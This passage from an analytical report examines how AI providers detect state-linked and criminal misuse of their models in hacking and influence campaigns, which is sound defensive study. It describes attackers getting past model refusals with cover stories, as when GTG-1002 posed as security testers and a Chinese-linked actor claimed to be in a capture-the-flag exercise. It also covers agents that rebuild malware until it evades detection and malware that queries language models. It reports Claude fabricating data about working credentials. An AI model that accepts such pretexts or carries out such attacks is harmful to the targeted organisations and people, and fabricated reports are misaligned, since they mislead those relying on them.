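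GTG-10007's use of agents for research and scanning went beyond the limited use that Microsoft had described in March, but its members still carried out intrusions themselves. One group's activity is not enough to tell how much other groups have increased their use of agents.

### Ten million accounts

State-linked users are so rare that even an excellent detector would mostly flag other people at these stages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts and state-linked actors hold 100 of them. A detector for suspicious research and tool-building that catches 99 of those 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other accounts would still produce about 10,000 false flags.

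The detector finds 99 of the 100 state-linked accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000 innocent accounts. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

At half an hour per alarm, one analyst would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years, to review them all. Banning every flagged account would be quick but would punish about a hundred innocent users for each attacker. To reach 50% precision with this signal alone, the provider would have to cut the rate of wrong flags to 1 in 100,000, which is unlikely when attackers and testers send the same text.

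A second signal can help much more. Suppose the provider also looks for signs of a later stage, such as attempts to enter a live network. This signal is less exact, catching 99% of state-linked accounts and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If the two signals are independent, the second catches 98 of the 99 state-linked accounts the first flagged. It also flags 100 of the 10,000 false alarms. Precision rises to 98 / (98 + 100), or about 50%, and the analyst has roughly 200 accounts to examine.

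Independence means that an innocent account that sets off the first signal is no more likely than any other innocent account to set off the second. Security testers break this assumption because they research vulnerabilities and then try to enter live networks, as their clients pay them to do. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from testers and that half of these also set off the second signal. The other 6,000 set it off at the same rate as before, which adds 60. That leaves 2,060 false alarms and lowers precision to about 4.5%.

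| Signals | State-linked accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Both, independent | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Both, with half of the flagged testers setting off the second | 98 | 2,060 | 4.5% |
| Both, with every false alarm setting off the second | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |

In general, precision equals 98 / (98 + 10,000*q*), where *q* is the share of the first signal's false alarms that the second signal repeats. The second signal's error rate across all accounts affects precision only through *q*, so a provider should look for signals that testers seldom set off. One example is GTG-10007's attempts on appliances belonging to several governments, since few testers work for several governments. Another is a tip from a company that has seen the actor's servers, because it does not depend on what the user asked the model.

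A provider that requires two signals will miss attackers who don't also use its model at the later stage. If only 40 in every 100 state-linked users use it at both stages, the provider ends up with about 39 true alarms and 100 false ones. Precision is still 28%, but the provider misses about 61 of the 100 attackers. In a company's network, one detection at any stage can stop an attempt, and a provider that needs evidence from two stages before it acts gives up some of that advantage.

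The provider also has to wait, perhaps until the attack has begun. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) describes a campaign from Google's September report in which attackers planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. Their AI agents researched vulnerabilities, scanned infrastructure and exploited chosen targets, and the attackers stole more than 23,800 secrets. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) calls the actor financially motivated, so this was crime rather than espionage. But Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reported in November that state-linked groups were also adopting such systems. A provider may have weeks between the first and second signals when a campaign takes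 months, but it would have had a few hours at most in the campaign Google described.

### Blocking and verified access

A provider could avoid the wait by refusing all requests for exploits and vulnerability research. Security professionals have a strong objection to this, because defenders need that work too. A tester often has to run a known attack to find out whether a client's server is open to it. A manufacturer that wants to fix a flaw has to find it before somebody else does.

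The false alarms in the example fall disproportionately on testers. If 20,000 of the 10 million accounts belong to testers, the 4,000 testers whom the detector wrongly flags are a fifth of the group. Among all other innocent users, it flags about 1 in 1,700. A detector with an overall error rate of 0.1% can therefore work badly for testers, whose job is to stop attackers.

Restrictions would probably hinder attackers less than legitimate testers. Attackers can divide a task into harmless-looking parts, or move to another provider or a model they run themselves, while a tester with an employer and a contract has less freedom to do so. Google's experience supports this objection. Its agent Big Sleep helped find a vulnerability that attackers were about to use, which let Google stop them, and another agent, CodeMender, repairs serious flaws automatically. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and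 Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Only attackers would benefit from that change if defenders lost access to these models.

Attackers also use some of the same tools as penetration testers, who are authorised to test a network by attacking it. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises companies on intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar agentic frameworks built for penetration testing. A rule that blocked every request from such frameworks would also block the testers they were built for.

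Anthropic's September report, which covers eight months of misuse, offers some evidence on the other side. It found no malicious cyber activity on the company's Fable and Mythos models, which have the strictest safeguards. This may mean that the safeguards deter attackers or stop them early, that older models were good enough for the attackers' purposes, or that some misuse went unnoticed. The report's evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but a provider that relaxed its strictest limits because of the defenders' objection would be taking a real risk.

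Verified-access programmes, such as the one Anthropic runs for defenders, try to address the objection by keeping strict rules for the general public and relaxing them for people who can show who they are and why they need the model.

Verification can also improve detection. If every tester in the example enrolled and the provider monitored them separately, the first signal would produce 6,000 false alarms among the remaining accounts, and an independent second signal would reduce these to 60. Precision would be about 62% if all the state-linked accounts stayed in the general pool. If only half of the testers enrolled, precision would be only about 8%, because the rest would still trigger both signals. A provider therefore has a reason besides fairness to testers to make enrolment easy.

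Easy enrolment also helps impostors, and some applicants are hard to classify even when their documents are genuine. The Changsha student with an internship at a security company had a more convincing background than many beginners in the field. In another case from Anthropic's report, an extortionist claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting bugs to two of the companies they had broken into. If the claim is true, this person could have shown a provider a real record of helping companies. Stricter rules on employment would exclude such people, but also independent researchers and students with no employer to vouch for them.

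Approved accounts are attractive to attackers. Anthropic found groups that tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, and one criminal actor tried and failed to reach a pre-release Claude model by more than a dozen routes. A stolen key makes an attacker's requests look like those of its owner, and if the owner is a verified tester, requests for exploits will look normal. The provider still has to monitor what verified users do and compare it with the work they said they needed the model for.

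## Live intrusions, from delivery to theft

From the delivery stage onwards, an attack reaches the victim's computers, and defenders can examine the emails, files and network traffic. How much of this activity an AI provider can see depends mainly on how the attacker uses its model.

Some attackers ask the model for advice and carry out the attack with other tools, so the provider sees their questions but not the attack. Others set the model up as an agent that runs the tools itself, and the provider receives the commands and their results. A few have built calls to a model into their malware. Those requests come from the victim's device and may contain some of the victim's data.

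### Advice during an attack

In October 2025 OpenAI described a group of Chinese-speaking users who asked ChatGPT for phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. A typical email was a short, polite note from an invented academic or conference organiser. The users also asked for help with code to encrypt messages between a backdoor and its server.

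These requests concern the delivery and command-and-control stages, but OpenAI saw neither take place. It used outside evidence to tie the users to real attacks. Their activity overlapped with that of groups the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had described, and at least one account was registered to an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages.

Correctly linking users to a campaign does not show which stages the model helped with. OpenAI banned Korean-speaking users whose activity overlapped with a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but it found no evidence that its models had produced the campaign's malware.

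Google has more ways to check, because it also investigates attacks. A group it tracks as UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is good confirmation of delivery, but it doesn't show whether any recipient fell for the messages. The evidence is weaker for Temp.HEX, a group based in China that used Gemini to compile details on people in Pakistan. The group soon included similar targets in a campaign, but Google saw no direct targeting that resulted from the research.

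Users who want help with a program sometimes paste in code that reveals sensitive details. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros, also known as Muddy Water, asked Gemini about a script that contained the domain of its command server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. The group had accidentally given Google an indicator from the sixth stage, command and control, that a more careful group would have removed.

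In another case, a Chinese-linked actor asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system it had already compromised. Gemini declined, but gave useful help after the actor claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking competition. Google notes that the same questions would be harmless from a real competitor. A model that only gives advice cannot verify the user's account of where the system is and who owns it.

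### GTG-1002 and its six phases

During a live intrusion, an AI agent receives replies from the target system itself. The best-documented example is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic calls the operators GTG-1002 and has high confidence that they are state-sponsored, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The roughly thirty targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. VentureBeat put the number of breached organisations at four.

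The group connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking a model to other software. The group's own program tracked each attack, controlled when each phase began, and gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's shorter account, people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

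The full report describes six phases, which only roughly follow the kill chain.

1. Target selection. An operator entered a target, and the group's program set Claude to work on it. The operators supplied the cover story that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The provider received that story, but people had chosen the target before Claude was involved.
2. Reconnaissance. Claude catalogued the target's systems and login methods, often for several targets in parallel, and found hundreds of services. In one successful breach it also mapped the internal network and picked out the databases. The replies from these systems passed through the model, so the provider received them too.
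3. Finding and exploiting flaws. Claude looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the code worked and wrote a report. An operator read the report and approved the attack, and only then did Claude break in. In Anthropic's example, Claude's part took one to four hours and the operator's two to ten minutes.
4. Passwords and movement. Claude collected passwords and certificates inside the network, tried them on other systems, and worked out what each one opened. Operators reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems. Claude's false reports of working passwords probably cost the group the most time here.
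5. Data theft. In a second example, Claude logged in to a database, copied account details, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. This took two to six hours. An operator then spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take.
6. Documentation. Claude kept written records of services, passwords and stolen data, so that operators could pause an attack or hand it to somebody else. The evidence suggested to Anthropic that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

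The hidden account in the fifth phase is an example of installation, which the kill chain places two stages before theft. Command and control also looks different from the 2011 model, in which an operator manually sends instructions to a backdoor. GTG-1002 left most of that work to Claude, so part of its control channel ran through Anthropic's service.

The provider could therefore see much of the activity until the handover to other teams. If those teams worked by hand or with another company's model, the provider would have seen none of their work. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude.

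Anthropic could tell from two patterns in the traffic that the model was doing the work and not just giving advice. At the peak, the group made several requests per second, which no person could do. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, as one would expect if it was sorting stolen files. A cover story does not hide either pattern. But legitimate coding agents also work fast and read a lot, so the patterns are better evidence of an agent than of an attacker.

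Claude also occasionally made up data. In 2025 Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also make the sixth phase less useful to an investigator, because Claude's record of the campaign may list access that the group never had.

The two timed examples allow a rough check of the estimate of Claude's share. In the third phase, the operator worked for between two minutes in about four hours and ten minutes in seventy, or 1% to 14% of the time. The database example gives almost the same range. Anthropic estimates that people did 10–20% of the total work. A higher figure is reasonable, since the operators also chose targets and made decisions elsewhere.

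### Criticism of the evidence

Many security researchers doubted the report. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces other defenders could look for in their own networks. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, another researcher, Daniel Card, called the disclosure a "marketing stunt". The Stack quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

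Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but asked which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, where the model had made things up, and how often people had intervened. The report partly answers the last question by describing the points where people gave approval. It does not compare Claude with ordinary automation, so her first question remains open.

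Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time". The 80–90% in Anthropic's report is Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it agreed to. The report doesn't give a refusal rate, which would have helped outsiders judge how well the cover story worked.

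Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. He agreed that the operation was not fully automatic. People had built the program that directed Claude, and he called building it the hardest part. He thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

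Klein gave some of the evidence for the attribution. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence because they fit any organised team in that part of the world. The infrastructure could be strong evidence, but the public cannot judge it because Anthropic has not published it.

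Private sharing helps the companies that receive the indicators, but the critics are right that it does not let independent researchers check the claims. Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is less damaging, because Anthropic itself wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and its main claim was about who operated them. However, if existing defences could detect those tools, some victims could have caught the intruders without the provider's help.

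Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a major American model when it could build its own. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the best tool available and the group accepted the risk. Either way, groups that care most about secrecy are less likely to appear in a provider's reports.

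### GTG-20006 and its self-repairing malware

Anthropic's September 2026 report partly answers Beaumont's objection by publishing indicators of compromise for several cases. One is GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor whose activity is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. It used AI throughout its operations, and its human operator intervened mostly to adjust the written instructions that guided Claude Code.

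For reconnaissance, the actor used AI to identify email and remote-access systems and to build lists of people to approach. It scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. For delivery, it used AI-driven workflows to register domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and monitor for successful infections. The actor mainly got into accounts through a form of phishing that abuses the legitimate sign-in process of cloud email services, so it didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

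The actor also reached some targets through hotels, a method Microsoft had described in July. It broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi and redirected traffic to its own servers, which offered the guests malware for Windows, Android and iOS. It then combined guest records from the hotels with data from the devices to choose whom to pursue further, such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

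To keep its access, the actor installed backdoors on computers and registered its own devices in victims' cloud accounts. Some of its Windows programs stopped victims' security software from receiving updates. The operator could manage the hijacked accounts from a console.

The actor copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

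Anthropic counts more than 20 targeted organisations. That figure covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks, so it is not a count of victims. Anthropic saw activity at every stage from reconnaissance to theft, so its account is detailed. But it could not prevent the actor from using AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

The most unusual part of the operation was a repair cycle for malware. Agents checked whether security products detected any of the actor's programs. If a program was detected, the agents modified, rebuilt and retested it, and repeated this until no product detected it. The actor then placed the new version on disposable servers for use in live attacks.

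This weakens the 2011 kill-chain paper's argument that attackers have to reuse their tools to keep costs down. The Lockheed Martin team could connect the three emails it studied partly because all carried the same backdoor, but the file hash of a GTG-20006 program might be out of date soon after a security company published it. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the cost back to defenders, but adds that capable attackers can outpace detection "at least in theory".

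An actor who rebuilds a program still needs servers, domains and a way to persuade people to sign in, and defenders can look for those. The repair cycle also leaves a new kind of evidence with the provider, because the agent has to read the old program and the detection result before it writes a replacement. The provider therefore has a record linking two programs that may look unrelated to a victim.

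### Malware that calls a model

PROMPTSPY is a backdoor for Android phones that the security company ESET first identified. One of its modules sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. The model returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and a position on the screen, and the malware carries out the action there. PROMPTSPY first became known for using the module to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps. Google found that the operator can supply other goals, so the module could probably do much more.

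A description of a screen may include the text on it, so if the victim has a message or a bank balance open, the provider could receive part of it. The provider would get a series of such fragments without the operator's side of the attack, and the victim would not know that a model was involved. PROMPTSPY can also record the victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later, which need not involve the model.

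A provider can interrupt malware that needs a new model response for each step by disabling its key, although it cannot withdraw advice the model has already given. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in the Play store. But the developers had prepared for this by letting operators send an infected phone a new Gemini key or server address without reinstalling anything, so a single ban may stop the malware only briefly.

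The Russian government-backed group APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in 2025. The malware was disguised as an image-generation program. It queried a language model for commands to collect information about the infected computer and copy documents, ran the commands without checking them, and sent the results to the group's server. Google describes this as the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

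The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed and whose weights anyone can download. The malware reached it through Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts models, so Alibaba could not see the requests. Hugging Face received them, but the access tokens were probably stolen, in which case the requests came under the token owners' names. The stolen documents went straight to the attackers, so Hugging Face saw the request to copy files but not the files themselves.

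Google also describes QUIETVAULT, which steals login tokens and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. To the provider, this would look like a paying customer searching their own files.

HONESTCUE makes recognition even harder. It prompts Gemini for the source code of a small program that downloads and runs another file, then compiles the answer in the computer's memory. According to Google, the request "is not malicious in its own right", since installers and updaters also download and run files. Google has not connected HONESTCUE to any known group and thinks a single person or small team was still testing the idea, so the case is better evidence of what is possible than of how states operate.

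Unlike a human user, all four of these programs send requests containing wording that the developer wrote into the program, so the same wording repeats on every infected machine. Once an investigator has found a copy, the provider can search its records for that wording, much as a network defender searches for a known file hash. If the malware contacts the service directly, the requests also come from the victims' internet addresses, which could help the provider warn them. HONESTCUE leaves no second-stage program on the victim's disk, so the provider's record of the exchange could be the easiest place to find the code.

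### Old playbooks and new agents

In October 2025, a month before the GTG-1002 disclosure, OpenAI concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain novel offensive capability from its models. Since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, some of which ran scams or influence operations rather than hacking. In the cyber cases, OpenAI found that its models had refused openly malicious requests and that users had mostly asked for harmless-looking pieces to use elsewhere.

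By September 2026, AI was carrying out or coordinating the attack in most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report. Anthropic said the method it had first documented with GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It also noted that public frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone much of the same tooling.

Google's findings showed a similar shift over the autumn. In its September report, Google described the change as incremental rather than a sudden jump to full autonomy, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Two months later, Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts had found an intrusion system that ran with no human in the loop at any stage.

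Google named the system exploit_agent. It compared widely used software before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit. Judging by the victims' data, the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google attributed the system to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or state. The system combined leading commercial models with models on the attackers' own machines, so a commercial provider would have received only some of its requests.

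State-linked groups are working on similar tools. SecurityWeek reported in September that one Chinese group was experimenting with an automated pipeline for breaking into networks and working inside them. Otto describes a China-linked group building an attack framework, probably for espionage. Google also saw the open-source frameworks CAIRN and PentAGI used in activity against an American aerospace organisation.

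These findings are compatible with OpenAI's 2025 conclusion, which was about new capabilities. GTG-1002 also used familiar methods and standard tools, but what changed was who carried out the steps. OpenAI's cases mostly involved advice and code, whereas Anthropic's involved a coding agent connected to live networks, where a provider can see more of the attack. All three companies also choose which cases to publish. Still, the 2025 conclusion is a poor guide to the end of 2026, when an agent can turn a newly patched flaw into a break-in by itself.

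### Breaches within hours

Most of the fastest cases with published times are criminal. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude in several of the intrusions that Anthropic disrupted. The credential theft Google disclosed in September was also criminal. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker built the system used in the theft from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The two GTG-1002 examples are the only espionage cases below.

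| Case | Steps covered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, exploitation example | First scan to a foothold in the network | 1–4 hours, plus 2–10 minutes of human review |
| GTG-1002, database example | Login to sorted data | 2–6 hours, plus 5–20 minutes of human review |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, cloud account | One stolen developer token to full control | About 3 hours |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, software provider | Theft of over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
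| Google's September case | Planning to mass theft of credentials | Under 6 hours |

GTG-1002's operators mostly worked from nine to six on weekdays, or about 45 of the 168 hours in a week. An attack that needed their approval on a Friday evening might have had to wait until Monday, giving Anthropic a weekend to notice it. Removing the human reviews would eliminate these waits, even though each review took only minutes.

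Google's exploit_agent already works without such pauses. According to Otto, speed is the clearest advantage of tools like this, but the tradeoff is that they leave noisy traces. A victim's defenders may therefore notice this kind of attack more easily, if they look in time.

The case is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. Otto also reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites. Most of them did not work and were probably AI-generated. Still, exploit_agent makes it much harder to argue that attackers will always need people to check the model's work, as they did in 2025.

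A simple calculation shows how little room this leaves for human review. Suppose that a provider's analysts look at flagged accounts every *T* hours and need *H* hours to act. An attack takes *D* hours from its first suspicious request to the theft, and can begin at any point between two reviews. If *D* is greater than *H*, the chance of stopping the theft is

(*D* − *H*) / *T*, up to a maximum of 1.

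If the analysts need one hour to stop the three-hour breach, a daily review would prevent the theft about 8% of the time (2 out of 24 cases). A review every six hours would raise this to 33%, and a review every two hours would catch it every time. If the analysts need three hours or longer, they will always be too late. These figures assume that the first suspicious request triggers a flag, which is optimistic if the attacker has a good cover story.

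Anthropic needed ten days to map GTG-1002's campaign. A provider that wants to prevent theft within hours must therefore block an account before knowing who is behind it or how far the attack has gone. Google's analysts expect criminals to favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to", one of them told ITPro. Automatic blocking is fast enough, but it will also interrupt security testers' paid work, since their agents send similar commands to similar systems.

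Late detection still helps, especially against spies. GTG-1002 apparently passed its access on for longer operations, and GTG-20006 repeatedly returned to the same kinds of targets. A warning after the first theft lets the victim change passwords and remove hidden accounts before the next one. Late detection can also help against fast criminals. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A provider that noticed the key a day late could still have cut off nearly all of that access.

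## Influence and surveillance campaigns

Many propaganda and surveillance campaigns don't involve breaking into a computer. For example, a government might want voters in a neighbouring country to distrust a candidate, so its employees open social media accounts under invented names and post that the candidate takes bribes. They don't exploit a software flaw, install a backdoor or send commands to an infected machine, so three of the seven stages in the 2011 kill chain are empty, and the last stage takes place in the minds of the people who read the posts.

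A company can inspect every email that enters its network and has a strong reason to do so, but nobody guards a public debate in the same way. A social media company can remove fake accounts only from its own platform, and readers see only the posts.

### Ten phases for online operations

Analysts were working on this problem well before AI providers began to publish cases. Schneier (2019) argued in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain* that attacks on democratic debate also involve a series of steps, and that listing them would show defenders where to intervene. *Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media* started from the 2011 model for the same task. But models of this kind each covered one type of abuse, and real operations combine several types. In 2016, for example, Russian military intelligence combined hacking with social media activity, leaks through a third party,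 and articles that fake personas placed in the press.

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposed a single model, the Online Operations Kill Chain, for any operation whose targets are people. Hutchins was one of the three Lockheed Martin analysts who wrote the 2011 paper, and the new model drew on work by threat investigators at Meta. It has ten phases and starts before reconnaissance, because operators usually need an internet address, an email address and an account that looks real before they can research their targets on social media.

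The right-hand column below draws on the cases that providers have disclosed since then.

| Phase | Example | What an AI provider may see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | Registering websites, renting offices | Little, unless the user wants help building a site or software |
| 2. Disguising assets | Inventing a persona with a stolen photograph | Often the biography, name or picture |
| 3. Gathering information | Collecting posts, researching targets | Often the material that the user wants analysed |
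| 4. Coordinating and planning | Sharing lists of targets and hashtags | Plans and manuals, if the user drafts them with the model |
| 5. Testing platform defences | Posting variations to see which ones a platform removes | Perhaps the variations, rarely the result |
| 6. Evading detection | Misspelling words that a filter looks for | Requests to make text sound human |
| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | Posting without trying to reach anyone in particular | The text, rarely the posting |
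| 8. Targeted engagement | Buying adverts, pitching articles to editors | The text, and any replies the user pastes in |
| 9. Compromising assets | Phishing for passwords | Anything from a draft email to a live intrusion |
| 10. Enabling longevity | Replacing accounts that a platform has banned | Mainly the return of the provider's own banned users |

The phases are modular, so an operation may skip some. When Nimmo and Hutchins applied the model to PeaceData, a fake news site run by the Russian Internet Research Agency in 2020, they found no evidence that the operators had compromised any accounts. An analyst who finds evidence of a late phase therefore can't assume that all the earlier ones took place, whereas a Lockheed Martin analyst who found a backdoor could. The claimed benefit to defenders is also smaller than in 2011. Breaking one link can disrupt "at least part of the operation",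 but stopping all of it may require breaking many.

None of the ten phases covers the effect on the audience. Nimmo and Hutchins define engagement as any attempt to interact with outsiders, whether or not it succeeds. They also restrict the model to behaviour that investigators can observe directly or demonstrate with high confidence, which excludes an operation's strategic goals. That restriction made sense for investigators at a social media company, who saw accounts and posts but had to guess at the orders behind them. An AI provider may have the orders in its records but be unable to see the posts.

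### Before and after publication

Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September 2026 report and wrote, "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." A social media company usually finds an operation when its content is already circulating, whereas Anthropic may find it while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material. Anthropic relies on public research and on data from other companies to learn what happens after an operation goes live.

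A provider that detects an influence operation early can stop it before it finds an audience. Anthropic banned an account that a French advertising agency had used to write for about 70 fake news sites. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little evidence that real people read most of the content it identified. The ban's effect is hard to judge because the sites might never have found readers anyway.

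An operator may also make the most important decisions before using the model, and the provider sees planning only when the operator asks the model for help with it. In Kenya, one person had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 but had already decided on the messages.

Anthropic's statement is too pessimistic about operations that depend on conversation. Operators working in the interest of an Iranian opposition group had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political discussions with his contacts in his name. In a state-aligned case, a Chinese-speaking operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude drafted the recruitment messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. In both cases the provider received part of the engagement, including words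 written by the targets.

Providers sometimes also see operators' audience figures. A company in Istanbul used Claude Code to build dashboards for about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. One dashboard recorded engagement in the millions for a senior official. The figures came from the operator's own tools, on a platform built to generate artificial engagement, and Anthropic could not verify them.

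### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The operation against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi left a record on both sides of the gap, because the same ChatGPT user brought OpenAI first the plan, which the model refused, and then an account of the results. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan of October 2025 had six parts:

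1. Post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them.
2. Attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents.
3. Use fake accounts and real internet users to create pressure over the cost of living.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Stir up anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China.
6. Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

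The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. At the end of the month, the user brought back a status report whose five main topics matched the first five parts of the plan. It did not mention Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags, one of which means "right-wing symbiont".

The hashtag gave OpenAI an unusual term to search for. From late October, it appeared alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections. One meme was a photograph of a nationalist group's representative with Takaichi pasted in. In November, accounts posting the same memes began to use a hashtag with the same meaning in more natural Japanese. A YouTube channel had put both hashtags on versions of one video, which suggested to OpenAI that the operators had updated their slogan.

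The campaign drew few views. On 28 November, none of the channel's versions of that video had more than four views, and the campaign's most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. These figures probably leave out part of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

One X account connected the campaign to older ones. It used the hashtag on 19 November, and its only earlier activity was in January 2025, when it insulted the dissident Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The ChatGPT user had described attacks on both. A single account is weak evidence of a connection, but the evidence was public and the user had not supplied it.

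The user's other reports described an organisation with 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams elsewhere, and more than 100 tactics. According to the reports, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts (0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. This low figure is more believable than the reports' more flattering claims, because officials have much more reason to exaggerate success to their superiors than to invent failure.

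A campaign that fails to reach the public can still hurt the person it targets. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported in October 2023 that such material spread on the Chinese internet that August, and OpenAI found that an X account presented as his funeral committee had posted an obituary on 24 August. In another report, the user claimed that operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements broke the law. If this happened, the intended audience was one person, so view counts would not measure the harm.

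### Seven posts from one prompt

In the Takaichi case, the posts that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. But Fish Food, OpenAI's name for an operation connected to the Russian media network Rybar, used ChatGPT to generate much of its material. OpenAI could therefore search the internet for exact copies, and it found six of the seven posts for X that a user had generated with one prompt.

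According to X's statistics, the most popular of the six had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. OpenAI concluded that the difference had more to do with the accounts' followers than with the use of AI. The account behind the most popular one had more than 600,000 followers, while the account behind the least popular had 827.

The numbers support this up to a point. The first account had about 725 times as many followers as the second, but its post received roughly 2,600 times as many views. That is one view for every four followers, compared with one for every fourteen or fifteen on the second account. Wording, timing or recommendations by X's software could explain the rest of the difference, but six posts are too few to tell. The use of AI cannot explain it, since all six posts came from the same batch.

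The provider could not tell the successful post from the failed one. Both were lines in the same answer, and nothing in the request showed which would go to an account with a large following. OpenAI also could not establish how the text got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts on X and Telegram, some of which also posted material from other sources. To judge the danger of a request for short political comments, a provider needs to know who will publish them, but the user has no reason to mention it.

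The same user drafted sales proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000, and another proposed what appeared to be an election interference team on the ground. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals. The bids may have failed, or the work may have left no trace online. A provider that counted every plan in its records as a campaign would overstate the threat.

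### The Breakout Scale

Providers can learn little about audiences from their own records, so OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. The scale's six categories measure how far an operation's content spreads between platforms, between communities, and into the wider media.

| Category | Where the content has reached | Example |
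|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | The Kenyan posts written in batches of 50 |
| 2 | Several platforms, with no breakout beyond the operation's own network | The French agency's 70 news sites |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fish Food, at the top of the category |
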